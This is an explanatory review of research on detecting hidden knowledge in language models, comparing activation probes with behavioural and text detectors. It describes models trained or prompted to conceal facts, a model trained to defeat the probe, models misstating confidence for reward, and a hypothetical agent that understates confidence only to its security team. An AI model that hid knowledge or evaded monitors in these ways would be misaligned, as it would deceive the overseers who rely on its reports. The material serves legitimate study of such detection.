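A detector's AUC is here the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hidden answer higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The internal reading had an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector that used only the model's outward behaviour and 0.517 for one that used only the text.

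An AUC of 0.718 is modest. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of unknown answers would catch only about 20 percent of hidden ones. The behavioural detector would catch about 13 percent.

The engineer could do better with facts she had planted herself, because she would know the right answers. She could pick one of four values at random for each of five settings and record them in a restricted file. If the reading worked as well on her agent as on Dingeto's model, the right value would have the highest score 82 percent of the time if the agent knew it and 25 percent if it didn't. The reading would then be about 380 times as likely to get all five values right if the agent knew them as if it didn't.

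The internal reading had its largest advantage over the behavioural detector when the model hid what it knew by confidently giving wrong answers. In a separate test, Dingeto prompted Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers and compared them with its honest answers to the same questions. As the model gave its wrong answers higher probabilities, the AUC of the behavioural detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of the internal reading stayed near 0.95. These figures aren't comparable with 0.718, because the test included only questions whose answers the model knew. The test also differs from the engineer's case, because the model sounded sure of a wrong answer, while the engineer's agent says it is unsure of a right one.

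Behaviour was more revealing in two models that other researchers built. These models tended to hesitate over their wrong answers. The AUCs for the two models were 0.89 and 0.85 using the internal reading, 0.85 and 0.86 using behaviour, and 0.93 and 0.90 using both.

The detector needs a copy of the model from before it learned to hide anything, which the engineer may not have. A model can also learn to defeat the detector. Dingeto trained one model to hide its answers from both the internal reading and the user. The reading then gave the right option the highest score only 34 percent of the time, about the same as for questions the model didn't know. But the model gave the right answer just 11 percent of the time, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. As with a defendant who scores below chance on a forced-choice test, its answers showed that it was using knowledge the reading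 had missed.

### Concealment in larger models

An auditor may not know which topic a model is hiding knowledge about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether this concealment could be detected from the model's writing on other topics. They trained or prompted models to conceal what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars. They then had the models write short stories on unrelated themes and used a classifier to try to tell these stories from those of honest models.

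The classifier was right about 98 percent of the time for models trained to conceal and 63 percent for models instructed to conceal, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ten graduate students who read such stories were right 70 and 64 percent of the time, respectively, though they often disagreed about individual stories.

When models were instructed to conceal, their concealment was harder to detect in larger models. On the four largest (Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5), the classifier did no better than guessing, even after training on stories from the model it was judging. Concealment that models had learned through training remained easy to detect in every size of Qwen3 tested, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

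The trained models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, so the classifier may have detected damage from the training rather than concealment. Also, a model that follows an instruction to hide what it knows about athletes has nothing to hide in a story about something else, so a capable model might write the same story it would have written without the instruction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that large models can hide a fact while using it, but it does suggest that the engineer can't rule out concealment by looking at an agent's unrelated work.

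### When a probe seems to find hidden knowledge

Dingeto's method is a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts something from a language model's activations. A probe can detect a distinction that the model's answers don't show, even when the model is hiding nothing. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe distinguished the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

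Most of this information was already in the model's output probabilities. The model always gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", but the margin was usually smaller when the conclusion was invalid. This margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. When Villuri and colleagues required a larger margin before counting an answer as "YES", accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. An auditor could have mistaken the model's strong bias towards "YES" for concealment of answers it knew. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the probe had almost no advantage over the output probabilities, with an AUC of 0.989 against 0.980.

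Some of the probe's success also came from the wording of the conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, and with premises from a different problem it reached 0.83. Many of the invalid conclusions evidently looked wrong on their own. When an invalid conclusion only swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.59 without premises and 0.92 with the right ones. For these conclusions, the probe was mostly detecting something the model had computed from the premises. Villuri and colleagues also tested their probes on forms of argument that they had left out of training, so the probes could not have succeeded by memorising particular forms.

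Another task removed the clues in the wording. An ant moved around a grid, and the model had to classify a given final position as right or wrong. Every wrong position was the true end of some other path, so a probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.50. On long paths, which the model could barely follow, the full probe reached only 0.58. On short paths it reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output probabilities, so the activations contained information that the output didn't. The engineer's randomly chosen settings would also leave no clues in the wording.

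Visible text was a bigger confound when models wrote their own conclusions. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the text, including its length and format, predicted whether the conclusion was correct with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text. If an agent's bad migration plans tend to be short, a probe that predicts which plans will fail may likewise be detecting only their length.

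### Information that a model doesn't use

Activations can also contain information that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect, even when the model hasn't been trained to hide anything. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four small models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. Probes detected the planted errors with AUCs above 0.98, and kinds of error they had not been trained on with AUCs above 0.91.

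The models' reports contained almost none of this information. When Goel and colleagues asked the models for confidence scores, the scores clustered at the two extremes, and answers at both extremes were wrong about equally often. When not asked for a score, the models almost never hedged.

The probes couldn't predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. When the models redid the step with the planted error, the probes flagged an error much less often, but the models' accuracy didn't improve. However, the models got at most 31 percent of these problems right even without a planted error. Stronger models might make better use of the information in their activations.

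The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that the model never uses again. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask for more than a successful probe before they call an internal state belief-like. They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use requirement is that the model draws on the state when it decides what to output.

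Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the model's activations and seeing whether its answers change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of simpler features and removed some. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. The probe therefore picked up some information that the model used and some that it hardly used.

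Changing an answer in this way doesn't necessarily make it more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whatever the facts were.

Dingeto found that the model made at least some use of the direction in the lie detector test. Pushing a wrong option's activations in that direction made the model choose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. Kumaran and colleagues had similarly changed how often a model declined to answer by altering activations related to confidence. Dingeto could not establish that the model needs the lie detector direction to recognise an answer, so a model might recognise one without the reading showing it.

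### Using a fact while denying it

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied the case closest to the engineer's suspicion about her agent. They trained models to use a fact in their work but deny knowing it. One model, for example, gave advice that suited a female user but said it had no information about the user's gender. Despite this denial, it did about as well on new questions whose answers depended on gender as an ordinary model with the gender stated in its prompt.

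The training may have given the models only a habit of denying the fact, and the experiment didn't test whether they denied it because of the effect that would have.

The results of the internal readings depended on when the researchers took them. A model can refuse to answer "What is my gender?" without retrieving the answer, so its activations often showed no trace of the secret during the denial. The engineer should therefore take a reading while the agent is writing its migration plan as well as when she asks about the version. She might not need internal readings, because in two of the three kinds of model, some methods that used only the model's text exposed the secret more than 90 percent of the time and did better than the internal readings.

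A model can later use a fact without firmly believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they compared a model given the fact in its prompt with one trained on documents that treated it as true. With both methods, the model used most of the facts in later tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

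The difference appeared when they challenged the model. If a false fact came from the prompt, the model often abandoned it after being told to rely on common sense or after debating another model. It usually defended a false fact learned in training, unless the fact was absurd. The prompted model behaved like someone who accepts a premise for a task, while the trained model's behaviour was closer to belief.

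A standard truth probe didn't detect this difference and classified most of the false facts as true in both cases. A probe designed to find any difference between implanted and genuine facts was better at identifying the implanted ones, but Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't show disbelief. The facts might have looked different merely because the training documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Models could also behave inconsistently. One that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

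An agent may also use a fact that it can no longer state. Researchers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a model through further training, a process called *unlearning*. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, found that this could block direct answers about a fact more effectively than it blocked other answers that depended on the fact. One method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 72 percent on direct questions but by only 33 percent on questions that required ruling out alternatives. Other methods showed the opposite pattern, and ruling out alternatives may also make guessing easier. Even so, an agent that can't name a database version when asked might still write the right plan for that version, without having a policy of hiding what it knows.

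### What no experiment has yet combined

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) compared a model's stated probabilities with what it knew, which these experiments on later use did not do. It used a game that rewarded the model whenever a user gave it a task. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail, but low confidence on less than 2 percent of those it would probably complete.

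The game shows that incentives can change a model's stated confidence, but it rewarded overstatement. According to Arghal and colleagues' analysis, understatement can benefit an agent in this game only if users think fewer than half of all agents are honest. An agent trying to avoid questions about a restricted file has a different incentive, which they didn't test. They also didn't read the model's internal states, and the model had no hidden fact to use later.

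No published study appears to combine a model known to conceal a fact, its stated confidence in that fact and its later use of it. A researcher could do so by planting random database versions in a restricted file and comparing three agents. One never sees the file. Another sees it but has learned to hedge about everything. The third sees it and has learned to understate its confidence only when the security team will read the report. If the training works and the agents don't try to defeat the tests, the results should look like this:

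| Agent | Confidence stated to the security team | Accuracy of plans | Internal reading of the right version | Confidence stated to other readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the file | Low | Chance | Chance | Low |
| Hedges about everything | Low | High | Above chance | Low |
| Understates to the security team | Low | High | Above chance | High |

The internal reading distinguishes the agent that never saw the file from the one that hedges by habit and the one that conceals what it knows, but the accuracy of their plans already does that. Neither measure distinguishes habitual hedging from concealment, a difference that shows only when the reader changes. The internal reading would add more if an agent also hid its knowledge by planning for versions chosen at random, because its plans would then be no more accurate than those of an agent that had never seen the file.
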